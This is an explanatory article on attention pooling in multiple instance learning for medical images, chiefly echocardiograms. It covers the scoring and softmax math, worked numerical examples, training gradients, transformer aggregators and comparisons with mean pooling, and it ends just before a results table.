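# Attention Pooling over the Images of One Clinical Examination, and What Its Weights Reveal About the Decision

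## Many images and one label for the patient

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound examination of the heart. The operator records the heart from several standard probe positions on the chest, so one examination produces dozens of still images or short videos from different angles. Huang, Wessler and Hughes (2023), in *Detecting Heart Disease from Multi-View Ultrasound Images*, used routine examinations from a Boston hospital to grade aortic stenosis, a disease that obstructs the valve between the heart and the aorta. The median examination held 68 images, and most held between 27 and 97. Of the views the paper names, only the parasternal long-axis and short-axis views show the aortic valve. A cardiologist read each examination as a whole and recorded one severity grade. The record does not link the grade to particular images, and hospitals do not usually record which view an image shows.

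A computer model that reproduces the grade has to turn a variable number of images into one answer, with only one grade per patient to learn from. Researchers call this kind of training multiple instance learning (MIL). The examination is the *bag*, and each item in it is an *instance*, which can be a still image, a video frame, a video clip, a slice of a CT scan, or a small patch cut from a digitized microscope slide.

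Attention pooling is one way to build such a model. The model learns to assign a weight to each image and summarizes the examination as a weighted average. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) introduced the standard version in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* and hoped that the weights would also show doctors which images led to the diagnosis.

Models of this kind have three parts. An *encoder*, a neural network, turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that summarizes the image. A *pooling* step combines the embeddings, however many there are. A *classifier* turns the result into a *logit*, a raw score that is positive when the predicted probability of disease is above 50% and negative when it is below. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a logit s into this probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means about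 88%.

The usual measure of the model's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a model can reach 1 even if it overestimates every patient's risk.

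### Why the images have no labels

Routine care already produces the patient's label. Cardiologists write a report on every echocardiogram, and Aly, Taratynova and colleagues (2026) used such reports in *EchoAlign* to train a model on 2.87 million videos and images from 159 clinical centers with no extra annotation.

Labeling single images would require an expert to go back through each examination. *Case-level Breast Cancer Prediction for Real Hospital Settings* (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) points out that hospitals record only one final diagnosis for a mammography examination. *Attention based Multiple Instance Learning for Classification of Blood Cell Disorders* (Sadafi, Makhro and colleagues, 2020) describes marking every cell in a blood sample as laborious and as a source of disagreement between experts. Microscope slides are even harder to label, and *SLAM-AGS* (2025)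 cites their gigapixel size as a reason why training on labeled patches is often impractical.

Copying the patient's label onto every image to train an ordinary image classifier can give some images false labels. Pathak and colleagues describe a malignant case with five mammograms. The tumor is visible mainly in two images of the right breast and the left breast shows nothing abnormal, yet copying would label all five as cancer. Aly and colleagues describe the same fault in earlier echocardiography models, which paired each video with the full report. A model trained to link a video to a finding the video does not show can rely on whatever else correlates with the finding, such as scanner settings or the patient's other diagnoses. MIL applies the label only to the bag, so no image carries a false one. A MIL model can still learn these shortcuts, because if scanner settings predict the disease,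 they also predict it at the level of the bag.

### The standard assumption and where it fails

Classical MIL assumes something about how image labels would relate to the patient's label if anyone knew them. Suppose an examination has K images, and image k has a hidden label y_k, which is 1 if the image shows the disease and 0 if it does not. Ilse and colleagues write the patient's label Y as

Y = max(y_1, …, y_K).

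A bag's label is the maximum of its instance labels, so the bag is positive if and only if at least one instance is positive. A maximum does not depend on the order of its arguments, so a model that follows this assumption should give the same answer however the images are ordered. This property is called permutation invariance.

The assumption suits tasks where a rare finding decides the label. *Extreme Learning Machines for Attention-based Multiple Instance Learning in Whole-Slide Image Classification* (2025) is about detecting erythroblasts, which are immature red cells, in blood smears. The signal from even one such cell should reach the output, however large the bag. *WSD-MIL* (2025) applies the same rule to tissue slides, where one cancerous patch makes the slide positive. The question of which image is responsible for the label has a definite answer in these cases, but not in much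 of medicine.

Some diagnoses depend on how much of the sample is abnormal. In acute leukemia, immature white cells called blasts multiply, and doctors typically diagnose it when blasts exceed 20% of the cells. Singi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable multiple instance learning for hematologic diagnosis from peripheral blood smears*, therefore judged a common slide model unsuitable for their task, because it treats one positive instance as enough, and one blast does not change a patient's diagnosis. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) gives a similar example from gut biopsies, where one grade requires white cells to have infiltrated more than half of the crypts, the small glands of the gut lining.

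Other diseases are diffuse. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) classified brain scans slice by slice. They expect the signs of Alzheimer's disease to be scattered through many slices, so a scan can be positive even when no single slice is enough to show it. By contrast, a bleed in their CT data occupies 12 adjacent slices on average, and a small infarct may measure less than a centimeter.

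Measurements break the assumption more thoroughly, because no image can be "positive" for a number. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat:

EF = (V_ED − V_ES) / V_ED × 100%,

where V_ED is the ventricle's volume when full and V_ES its volume after contraction. A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after contracting has an ejection fraction of 58%. According to Gao, Yurk and Abu-Mostafa (2026), in *Learning from Scarce Labels*, cardiologists commonly estimate these volumes by tracing the chamber in apical views, typically the four-chamber and two-chamber views, and they report the result for the whole study. The number thus depends on two moments of the heartbeat and often on two angles. A single frame supplies one of each.

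Diagnoses that draw on several views together are harder to classify. Barrios, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Multiview deep learning improves detection of major cardiac conditions from echocardiography*, trained a network that takes three echo videos at once and combines information across them in its layers. They compared it with networks that took one view each and with the plain average of those networks' outputs. For any abnormality of either ventricle, the joint network reached an AUROC of 0.907, the average 0.889 and the best single view 0.851, so averaging recovered about two thirds of the gain. That label covers several possible findings, and different views may show different ones, which is compatible with the standard assumption. Diastolic dysfunction, a problem with how the heart relaxes and fills, is a better candidate for a diagnosis that draws on several views together.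 The joint network reached 0.836, the average 0.783 and the best single view 0.749, so averaging recovered well under half of the gain.

The evidence for a label may lie outside the images. Singi and colleagues took their labels from reports based on the bone marrow, so some of their leukemia patients had no detectable blasts in the blood. Their model still identified 75% of the patients whose blasts made up at most 1% of cells, perhaps because it detected changes in the other cells. The cardiologists who graded Huang and colleagues' examinations also had Doppler images of blood flow, which the model did not receive.

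The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) uses the name *collective assumption* for all the alternatives in which more than one instance determines the label. In its traffic jam example, every car in a photograph of a road is a positive instance, but one car is not a jam. Pathak and colleagues match such assumptions to ways of pooling image scores. They pair the maximum with the standard assumption, averaging with equal contributions from every image, and attention with a weighted version in which contributions differ and the model has to learn them. So attention pooling does not require the standard assumption, even though Ilse and colleagues started from it.

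### Pooling first or classifying first

The model always encodes the images first, but it can pool and classify in either order. Harvey and colleagues write f for the encoder, σ for pooling and g for the classifier. In *embedding-aggregation*, the model pools the embeddings and classifies the result, so the prediction is g(σ(f(x))). In *prediction-aggregation*, it classifies every image and pools the predictions, so the prediction is σ(g(f(x))). For an echocardiogram of 68 images, pooling first yields one summary embedding and one logit, while classifying first yields 68 logits, which the model then pools.

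Ilse and colleagues describe a trade-off between classifying each image before pooling and pooling the image embeddings before classifying. Classifying first gives each image a score, which helps in finding the important ones. But the true image labels are unknown, so the image classifier may train poorly and add error to the final prediction. Pooling first avoids that error but gives no image scores. Attention appealed to them because it pools embeddings and still gives each image a weight. *MambaMIL+* (2025) describes pooling embeddings as the mainstream approach for microscope slides.

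The two orders are closer than they look. Suppose the classifier is linear, so that the logit of an embedding h is w·h + b, and the pooling is an average with weights a_k that sum to one. Then

w·(Σ a_k h_k) + b = Σ a_k (w·h_k + b),

and, for the same weights, both orders give the same logit. The equality fails when the model pools probabilities instead of logits. Two images with logits 4 and −2 have an average logit of 1, which means 73%, but their probabilities are 98% and 12%, which average 55%. In general it also fails for maximum pooling and for classifiers with hidden layers. In practice the difference seems small: on four datasets of brain scans, Harvey and colleagues found roughly the same AUROC either way. Some individual results differed by up to 0.05, with wide uncertainty around them.

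### The kinds of examination

Bags range from a handful of images to tens of thousands. The thyroid examinations in *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* (Sherif, Elsayed and Deif, 2026) had a median of three images. In *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound*, Azzam, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained on whole fetal scans with a median of 298 frames. Only a small fraction of frames in such scans show the heart. The Stanford data in *Automated Deep Learning Phenotyping of Tricuspid Regurgitation in Echocardiography* contain 278,377 videos from 5,549 echocardiograms, or about 50 each. *Transformer-Based Hematological Malignancy Prediction from Peripheral Blood Smears in a Real-World Cohort* (Dasdelen, Kukuljan and colleagues, 2025) used an average of 478 single-cell images per patient.

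| Instances | Typical number per bag | Does order matter? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound images | Median 3 (thyroid), 68 (heart), 298 (fetal scan) | No, but the view does | Sherif and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Azzam and colleagues |
| Echo clips | About 50 | Not between clips; yes between the frames of a clip | *Automated Deep Learning Phenotyping of Tricuspid Regurgitation in Echocardiography* |
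| Mammograms | 4, though 7% of one hospital group's cases differ | No, but the side and view do | Pathak and colleagues |
| Head CT slices | 20 to 60 | Yes, neighboring slices belong together | Harvey and colleagues |
| Blood-cell images | 300 to 500 | No | Singi and colleagues; Dasdelen and colleagues |
| Slide patches | Up to tens of thousands | Position matters, but basic pooling ignores it | *WSD-MIL* |

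In an echo examination, the order of frames within a clip can matter even when the order of the clips does not. Freitas, Snaet and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model Fine-Tuning with Attention-based Multi-View Fusion*, replaced an existing model's original sampling with 16 frames spaced over one estimated heartbeat. That change alone cut the model's average error on ejection fraction from 6.97 to 5.77 percentage points. The encoder handles this timing and returns one embedding per clip. Freitas and colleagues tag each embedding with its view, and the pooling step receives the embeddings as an unordered set.

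A model that treats images as unordered loses more information from slices and patches than from images of blood cells, which have no informative arrangement. A bleed runs through adjacent slices, and the arrangement of tissue on a slide carries diagnostic information. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) refers to the loss of this tissue arrangement in its title.

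Because of these differences, a result for one kind of bag may not hold for another. Many of a slide's patches are redundant, so removing one might have little effect. In a set of four mammograms, only one may show the tumor clearly.

### Three questions about one set of weights

A diagnosis shown beside a row of highly weighted images raises three questions: whether the prediction for the patient is good, whether the weights find the diseased images, and whether the weights show what the model used. The literature often conflates them. Ilse and colleagues define key instances as those that "trigger the bag label", which could mean the images that show the disease or the images that influenced the model's prediction. Azzam and colleagues write that MIL can surface "the individual frames that drive its decision", and Sadafi and colleagues call attention a measure of each cell's contribution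 to the classification. Both are claims about how the model reaches its prediction, and a doctor's agreement that the chosen images look diseased would not establish them.

Testing the prediction requires only new patients with known diagnoses, and the AUROC or a similar measure summarizes the result. Testing *localization*, or whether the weights find the diseased images, requires a label for each image, which most hospital data lack. The brain CT data that Harvey and colleagues used are an exception, with a label for each of 752,803 slices. Localization also assumes that a single image can show disease, so it has no clear meaning for an ejection fraction.

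Better prediction for bags does not guarantee better prediction for instances, according to experiments cited in *Training image classifiers using Semi-Weak Label Data* (2021). Ilse and colleagues cite work in which models that found the key instances were more likely to label the bags correctly. These findings are compatible, because finding the right images may help a model label the bag correctly without being the only way to do so.

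Attention weights are *faithful* if they show what the model used. Testing this requires experiments on the model, such as removing images and recording how the prediction changes. Expert labels cannot establish this. For example, a model might grade aortic stenosis from a quirk in an image that does not show the valve, and give that image the greatest weight. A cardiologist would call the weight a mistake, even though it accurately reflects what the model did.

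## Computing the attention-weighted summary

The way a model computes its attention weights affects what they can show about its decision. ABMIL, the attention model of Ilse and colleagues, encodes each image as an embedding, scores it, converts the scores into weights, and classifies the weighted average of the embeddings. Many later systems change one part of this procedure.

### From images to a prediction

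Suppose an examination has K images. The encoder turns image k into an embedding h_k, a list of M numbers. The echocardiography system of Freitas and colleagues, which estimates ejection fraction, encodes 16-frame clips instead of single images. Each clip comes from one of two apical views, and M is 512.

A small two-layer network gives each embedding a single number, the attention score:

s_k = w·tanh(V h_k).

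V is an L × M matrix, so V h_k is a list of L numbers, each a different weighted sum of the embedding's entries. The function tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The dot product with w, a vector of L coefficients, then combines the results into one score. The model learns V and w during training and uses the same values for every image of every patient. Ilse and colleagues tried L = 64, 128 and 256 and saw only minor differences. With M = 512 and L = 128, the scoring network has 65,664 parameters, whereas image encoders commonly have tens of millions.

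Without tanh, the two layers would reduce to one weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Ilse and colleagues chose tanh because its output can be negative or positive, which they wanted for "proper gradient flow". It also keeps the score from exceeding the sum of the absolute values in w.

The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights:

a_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

Every weight is positive and the weights of one examination sum to 1. Only differences between scores matter: an image that scores one point higher than another gets 2.72 times its weight, and adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The model then forms the summary embedding

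z = Σ_k a_k h_k

and passes it to the classifier. The simplest classifier is linear, with logit c·z + b, where c is a list of M coefficients and b a constant. Freitas and colleagues instead pass the summary to two small nonlinear networks, one for the ejection fraction and one for whether the left ventricle is failing to pump normally.

Ilse and colleagues also proposed a *gated* version of the score:

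s_k = w·(tanh(V h_k) ⊙ sigm(U h_k)).

U is a second trainable matrix of the same shape as V, sigm is the logistic function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network now multiplies each of the L numbers from the tanh layer by its own gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that also depends on the image. The gate is useful because tanh is almost a straight line between −1 and 1, so if its inputs stay in that range, the network without the gate can compute little more than a weighted sum. The gate nearly doubles the size of the scoring network. In the original experiments, it helped on one of two tissue datasets and made no clear difference on the other.

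Freitas and colleagues tag each embedding as a four-chamber or two-chamber view, so the score can depend on the view as well as on what the clip shows. Such a model could learn to favor one view in nearly every patient, and a high weight would then reflect that preference more than anything particular to the patient.

### One examination of four images

In a small example, an examination has four images, the classifier is linear, and b is 0. The *image evidence* e_k = c·h_k is the logit the classifier would give to image k alone.

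| Image | Score s_k | exp(s_k) | Weight a_k | Image evidence e_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.610 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.225 | +3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.083 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.083 | −1 |

The exponentials sum to 12.107, and dividing each by this sum gives the weights. Because the classifier is linear, the logit is the weighted average of the image evidence:

0.610 × 0.1 + 0.225 × 3 + 0.083 × (−1) + 0.083 × (−1) = 0.569.

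The sum uses unrounded weights. The logistic function converts the logit of 0.569 to a probability of 0.64. Mean pooling would give each image a weight of 0.25, resulting in a logit of 0.275 and a probability of 0.57. Image 2 accounts for most of the attention model's logit, even though image 1 has by far the largest weight.

### Order, bag size and missing images

Changing the order of the four images only reorders the terms of the sums, so the result stays the same. Ilse and colleagues based their design on a theorem that any order-independent function of a set can be written as g(Σ f(x)), where f transforms each member and g transforms the sum of the results. Attention pooling fits this form if f returns both exp(s_k) h_k and exp(s_k) for each image. The model sums each quantity over the images, and g divides the first total by the second.

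The number of images can vary because z has M entries whether K is 3 or 300, and because the weights always sum to 1. Bag size still affects the result. If the operator had saved ten more images like images 3 and 4, each with a score of 0 and evidence of −1, the weight of image 1 would have fallen from 0.610 to 0.334 and the probability of disease from 0.64 to 0.46, with the original scores unchanged. An image needs a score of 4.2 to hold half of the total weight against 67 other images that score 0, and a patch needs 9.2 to do so against the other 9,999 patches of a large slide if they also score 0. If a patient has only one image, its weight is 1 whatever its score.

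Computers process patients in batches, and every patient in a batch needs the same number of slots. In their thyroid ultrasound model, Sherif and colleagues gave each patient ten slots, since no patient had more than ten images, and filled the spare ones with blank images. The median patient has three images and therefore seven blanks. Unless the model excludes them, blanks take weight from the real images. Even an embedding of all zeros gets a score of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so each blank would receive as much weight as image 3 in the example. Padding the example to ten slots with such embeddings would cut the weight of image 1 to 0.408 and the logit to 0.381.

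The remedy is a *mask*, a list that marks which slots hold real images. The model replaces the score of every spare slot with minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so spare slots get no weight and the weights of the real images sum to 1. Sherif and colleagues applied their mask in training and in use. Freitas and colleagues mask missing views in the same way. Their 1,123 examinations contain 2,159 videos, slightly fewer than two each, and if the two-chamber view is absent, the four-chamber view gets a weight of 1.

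The network scores each image separately, a limitation that motivates many later models. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) points out that an instance's attention value is the same whatever other instances are in the bag. This is true of an image's score, but its weight does depend on the other images, as the ten extra images show. Azzam and colleagues are therefore incorrect when they write that a frame's *weight* cannot depend on the rest of the bag. The ratio between two images' weights stays fixed, so image 1 always has 2.72 times the weight of image 2, even if a third image makes one of them redundant or shows that an apparent defect was an artifact.

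### Learning the weights from the patient's label

The training data has a label for each patient, but none for which images deserve a high score. Training starts with random values in V, w and the classifier, and adjusts them to reduce a loss on the patient's label. Ilse and colleagues maximize the log-likelihood, which is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy that Harvey and colleagues use. If p is the predicted probability of disease, the loss is −log p for a patient who has the disease and −log(1 − p) for one who does not. For the ejection fraction, Freitas and colleagues penalize the numerical error instead.

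The effect on the scores follows from the chain rule. Write S for the patient's logit and Y for the label, 1 or 0. For a linear classifier, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of image k is

(p − Y) · a_k · (e_k − S).

The factor p − Y is the error in the prediction. The factor e_k − S is the evidence of image k minus the weighted average over all the images. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so in a patient with the disease it raises the scores of images whose evidence is above this average and lowers the scores of those below it. In a healthy patient it does the opposite.

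Suppose the patient in the example has the disease, so the error is 0.64 − 1 = −0.36. The push on the score is +0.197 for image 2, −0.104 for image 1, and −0.047 each for images 3 and 4. Training thus moves weight from image 1 to image 2, though neither image has a label. If the patient were healthy, the push would be −0.349 for image 2 and +0.183 for image 1. Since all images share V and w, each push also changes the scores of similar images in other patients. If images like image 2 occur mainly in patients with the disease, the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones. If they are just as common in healthy patients, the pushes oppose each other, and the classifier also learns to stop treating such images as evidence of disease.

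This procedure reinforces any feature that helps predict the label, including shortcuts such as scanner settings. The factor a_k also makes the gradient for an image's score tiny when its weight is near 0, so a relevant image that starts with a very low score may take a long time to recover.

#### Why highly weighted images teach the encoder more

When researchers train the encoder together with the pooling, the loss also sends a gradient back through each embedding. For a linear classifier this gradient is

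(p − Y) · a_k · [c + (e_k − S) · ∇s_k],

where ∇s_k is the direction in which a change in the embedding raises its score fastest. The term with c is the direct path through the weighted average, and the other term is the path through the score. The weight a_k multiplies both. In the example it is 7.4 times as large for image 1 as for image 3, so image 1 tends to have much more influence on what the encoder learns from this patient. Mean pooling would give every image the same gradient at the embedding, and taking the maximum of the image predictions would train the encoder on the top image alone.

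Ilse and colleagues call attention a "gradient update filter" and give this as a reason their model did well with few training bags. The filter helps when the weights are roughly right, because the encoder then learns mostly from images that bear on the diagnosis, but it can do harm when they are wrong. Tang, Oin and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting End-to-End Learning with Slide-level Supervision in Computational Pathology*, studied this in tissue slides, where a model chooses among many patches. Early in training the weights are close to arbitrary, yet they may already concentrate on a few patches. The encoder then learns from uninformative tissue and its embeddings get worse, which in turn makes the weights worse. When they trained the models end to end, ABMIL had the most concentrated attention and the lowest accuracy of those compared. This fits their account, although the models also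 differed in other ways.

The danger is probably smaller for an examination with few images. With two clips, as in the system of Freitas and colleagues, the average weight is one half, and a clip loses most of its gradient only if the weights become very lopsided. They also started from an encoder that others had trained on more than 12 million pairs of ultrasound videos and reports, and updated it at one twentieth of the attention network's learning rate. In a fetal scan with hundreds of frames, the problem could be as serious as in slides, but Azzam and colleagues avoid it by freezing the encoder, so the labels train only the pooling and the classifier, and attention does not affect the embeddings.

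### Several sets of weights for one examination

Different signs of disease may appear in different images. In thyroid and breast ultrasound, for example, one view might show an irregular margin and another tiny calcifications. A single set of weights combines the images into one average, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2LUE* that one attention step tends to focus on the most prominent feature and suppress the rest. Their model learns several *queries*, vectors that each score the images separately, so each query has its own weights and produces its own weighted average. The model joins these averages end to end instead of averaging them again, so the classifier can treat each one differently.

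The model's training loss combines the usual cross-entropy with a term that balances missed cancers against false alarms, and neither requires the queries to differ. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which some queries favor different images, but the design does not guarantee this. Their breast examinations also have at most two images, so the queries have little room to differ. When a patient has only one image, every query must give it a weight of 1, and all the averages are identical.

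The slide model of Tang and colleagues creates parallel attention steps, often called *heads*, by cutting each embedding into equal parts and scoring each part separately with one shared network. A patch can then get a high weight for one part of its embedding and a low weight for another, so a single bad score is less likely to dominate what the encoder learns.

With several attention heads, an image has one weight per head. Suppose one head gives images A and B weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average weight is 0.5 for both images, the same as if each head had weighted them equally.

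### Letting the images exchange information

Azzam and colleagues give a clinical reason not to score each frame independently. In a fetal heart scan, how informative a four-chamber view is depends on the views of the outflow tracts, and a doctor discounts an apparent abnormality if a better frame of the same plane contradicts it. A model that scores each frame alone cannot make either comparison before it assigns the scores.

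*Transformer* aggregators make such comparisons through *self-attention*. From each embedding the model computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the embedding by a trainable matrix. The attention that image i pays to image j is

A_ij = exp(query_i·key_j / √D) / Σ_m exp(query_i·key_m / √D),

where D is the length of the queries and keys. The new vector for image i combines the values of all the images, weighted by A_ij. Where ABMIL has K weights, one layer of self-attention has a K-by-K table of them for each head, and after the layer every image's vector contains information from the others.

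Shao, Bian and colleagues (2021), in *TransMIL*, applied this method to tissue slides, reasoning that pathologists consider an area's surroundings and its relation to other areas. Their model adds a *class token*, an extra learned vector that takes part in self-attention as if it were another patch. The token's final state serves as the summary of the slide. Slides in one of their datasets averaged about 8,800 patches, or roughly 77 million pairs, so the model approximates self-attention by comparing patches through a small set of landmarks. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of its square. An echo examination of 68 images has only 4,624 pairs, so it does not need this approximation.

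TransMIL also encodes position by arranging the patches in a square grid between its two self-attention layers and mixing neighboring ones. Separate ultrasound images have no comparable layout, and their place in the file is a poor guide to what they show. Azzam and colleagues therefore left position out of their fetal ultrasound model, so its prediction does not depend on the order of the frames. They used two layers with four heads each and masked the padding with minus infinity. Because they had only 692 training patients, they also made the layers narrower than usual; the conventional width would have added about 8.4 million parameters per layer.

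The flexibility becomes a drawback when the bags change. The scans that Azzam and colleagues trained on typically had hundreds of frames, whereas examinations in their outside dataset had a median of four, which someone had already selected. A self-attention model trained on large mixed bags would receive a kind of input that was absent from its training data. To make the bags more alike, the researchers used a separate classifier to remove frames that do not show the heart, and capped the number of frames.

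A transformer has no single list of weights to show a doctor, so its designers have to choose how to compute one. Azzam and colleagues take the class token's attention to each frame in the last layer, average it over the four heads, and rescale it to sum to 1 over the real frames. They warn that their aggregator also returns another set of per-frame weights by default, which are meaningless because they come from a part of the network that the training loss does not train.

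Even the right list of attention weights is harder to interpret for a transformer than for ABMIL. ABMIL multiplies the weight of frame 5 by an embedding that the encoder computed from frame 5 alone. In the last layer of a transformer, the vector at frame 5's position may already contain information from frame 9, so high attention to it could mean that frame 9 mattered. The list also omits any information that passed between frames in the earlier layer.

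EchoAlign, the echo model that Aly and colleagues trained on reports, combines self-attention with several queries, each with a fixed subject. The encoder produces 13 vectors for each video, one for the whole video and one for each of 12 heart structures, such as the mitral valve. Two layers of self-attention exchange information among all the vectors of a study, again without any record of order. Thirteen learned queries then pool the result, one for the whole study and one for each structure. During training, the researchers usually mask views that do not show a structure, so the mitral valve query cannot give weight to a view without the valve. That query's weights would at least relate to a known subject, unlike those of the queries of Zhang and colleagues. In use, however, the model receives no view labels, and every query can draw on every video.

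### From frames to clips to the study

Ultrasound examinations consist largely of video, so a model can either pool the frames of each clip and then pool the clips, or pool all the frames in the study at once. Pooling all frames at once gives long clips more weight. If a study has one clip of 100 frames and one of 20, and all frames have equal scores, the longer clip gets 83% of the weight. Pooling in two steps gives each clip half, whatever its length, if the clips also have equal scores.

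*Leveraging Gait Patterns as Biomarkers* (2025) spells out the version with attention at both levels. Its task is to detect scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, from videos of people walking. The model groups a person's frames into phases of the walk, pools the frames within each phase by attention, and pools the phases by attention again:

H = Σ_k α_k h_k, with h_k = Σ_t β_kt f_kt.

Here f_kt is the embedding of frame t in phase k, β_kt is the frame's weight within its phase, and α_k is the weight of the phase. The same formula works for an echo study if k stands for a clip. A frame's share of the summary is the product α_k β_kt, so a frame with weight 0.5 in a clip with weight 0.1 makes up 5% of it. Displaying only the frame weights would make that frame look ten times as important.

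For the first step, *Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification* (2026) compares four ways to combine frames. The model can classify every frame and take the most common answer, average the frame embeddings, weight them by attention, or pass them through a transformer. Taking the most common answer requires copying the video's label onto every frame in training, which brings back the problem of false labels. *CardiacCLIP* (2025) weights frames by attention to estimate ejection fraction, because some phases of the heartbeat are more informative than others. But ejection fraction depends on the difference between the full and the contracted ventricle, and a weighted average merges the two into one vector. The model can still compare them only if the encoder stores the two phases in different parts of the embedding.

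A video encoder avoids this problem by processing the frames together and in order. Freitas and colleagues use one for the first step, after estimating the length of the heartbeat from changes in the ventricle's area. They apply attention only at the second step, between the two views.

Some systems use no learned weights at the second step. Chan, Goldfinger and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Concept Automated Framework for Intraoperative Transesophageal Echocardiography*, worked with ultrasound recorded from inside the esophagus during heart surgery, with more than 100 clips per operation. Their encoder turns 32 frames from each clip into a vector. The system then sums and normalizes the clip vectors, separately for the periods before and after the surgical repair, and passes the result to a small network.

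An earlier system, described in *Automated interpretation of congenital heart disease from multi-view echocardiograms* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), used videos of 1,308 children from five standard views. It first used attention to combine the frames of each video, however many there were, and then passed the views to the network in a fixed order. The fixed order let the network treat each view differently without a tag, but a person or program must first identify the views, so Wang and colleagues added a view detector.

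What attention weights compare depends on where the attention is applied. In the system of Wang and colleagues, the weights compare moments within a video and do not rank the five views. In that of Freitas and colleagues, a weight of 0.8 on the four-chamber clip ranks it above the two-chamber clip, but does not show which of the higher-ranked clip's 16 frames mattered.

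## Choosing between averaging and attention

Mean pooling is a special case of attention pooling. If the scoring network gives all K images the same score, each image gets a weight of 1/K. Attention can therefore match averaging in principle, but it has to learn its scores from the labels of a limited number of patients and may learn bad ones. Whether attention works better than averaging depends a good deal on how many of the images show evidence of the disease.

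### Focal and diffuse evidence

Suppose an examination has 60 images. One shows the disease clearly and has image evidence of +6, while the other 59 lean slightly against it, at −0.2 each. With a linear classifier and no constant term, mean pooling gives a logit of

(6 − 59 × 0.2) / 60 = −0.097,

or a probability of 0.48. Now suppose attention scores the one telling image 4 points above the rest. Since exp(4) is 54.6, its weight is 54.6 / (54.6 + 59) = 0.48. The logit rises to 2.78 and the probability to 0.94.

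If 12 of the 60 images had evidence of +6, mean pooling would give a logit of 1.04 and a probability of 0.74. Attention would raise the probability above 0.99, but both methods would give the right answer.

The example is a little unfair to averaging, because it keeps the evidence values fixed. A classifier trained with mean pooling can learn larger coefficients and a different constant. It also only has to rank patients correctly to get a good AUROC, and a healthy patient with 60 images at −0.2 would get a logit of −0.2, which is lower than −0.097. What limits averaging is noise. Suppose the evidence of each image varies independently with standard deviation σ, and the disease raises the evidence of r images out of K by an amount Δ. The average then rises by rΔ/K, while its noise is σ/√K, so the ratio of signal to noise is

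rΔ / (σ√K).

In the example, Δ is 6.2 and K is 60. If σ is 1, a single telling image gives a ratio of 0.8, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 if the noise is normally distributed. Twelve telling images give a ratio of 9.6 and almost perfect ranking.

Attention has the opposite weakness, since it amplifies whatever it scores highly. For example, a healthy patient might have one image with an artifact that looks somewhat like disease, with evidence of +2, and 59 other images with evidence of −0.2 each. If attention scores the artifact image 4 points above the rest, the patient's predicted probability of disease is 0.70, compared with 0.46 under mean pooling.

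Attention should help most when the evidence is *focal*, meaning that it sits in a small share of the images, and less when it is *diffuse*. It should also help less when the bag is small, as in a thyroid or breast examination with two or three images, because plain averaging dilutes the evidence less and still gives one informative image out of two half the weight.

### The results of 2018

The original evidence for attention pooling came from small datasets. Ilse and colleagues first tested it on artificial bags of handwritten digits. A bag was positive if it contained at least one 9, so only the 9s were evidence for a positive label. With 50 to 150 training bags of about ten digits each, attention reached a clearly higher AUROC than the alternatives. With enough training data, all the models performed similarly, including the one that averaged embeddings.

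They then classified images of stained breast and colon tissue. They cut each of the 58 breast images into as many as 672 patches. For the 100 colon images, they took a patch around each marked cell nucleus, which gave about 224 patches per image.

| Pooling | Colon, AUROC | Breast, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of patch predictions | 0.866 | 0.719 |
| Maximum of embeddings | 0.918 | 0.650 |
| Mean of embeddings | 0.940 | 0.796 |
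| Attention | 0.968 | 0.775 |
| Gated attention | 0.968 | 0.799 |

On the colon images, attention scored 0.028 higher than the mean of the embeddings. On the breast images, plain attention did slightly worse than the mean, and gated attention tied with it. The standard errors were about 0.01 to 0.02. They come from repeating the experiment five times on the same images, so they do not measure how much the results would change with another 58 patients. Ten-fold cross-validation on 58 images leaves only about six to test in each fold.

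In these experiments, Ilse and colleagues trained the encoder together with the pooling, which gave attention an advantage that disappears when the encoder is frozen. Averaging the predictions for single images was one of the best methods on several later datasets, although Ilse and colleagues had written that the mean is "definitely a bad MIL pooling to aggregate instance scores", and their own results supported this.

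### Nine tasks on brain scans

Harvey and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with nine classification tasks on seven datasets of brain scans. Three tasks concern Alzheimer's disease, two concern bleeding inside the skull on CT, and four concern covert infarcts and white matter disease on routine MRI scans from a Californian health system. Covert infarcts are small strokes that caused no noticed symptoms. White matter disease is damage that often shows on several slices but is more common in certain regions.

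The encoder was an existing vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers froze it, so the methods differed only in the pooling and the classifier. They tuned the learning rate and regularization strength over the same grid for each method and chose the final model on validation data. For the public datasets, they kept all of a patient's scans in the same subset and repeated the split three times. For the Californian data, they split by hospital site five times, so that the test scans came from sites that were not in the training data.

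Besides ABMIL and TransMIL, the comparison included *smooth attention pooling* (SmAP), which makes each slice's embedding more like those of its neighbors before computing attention weights. The table gives the average AUROC on test data.

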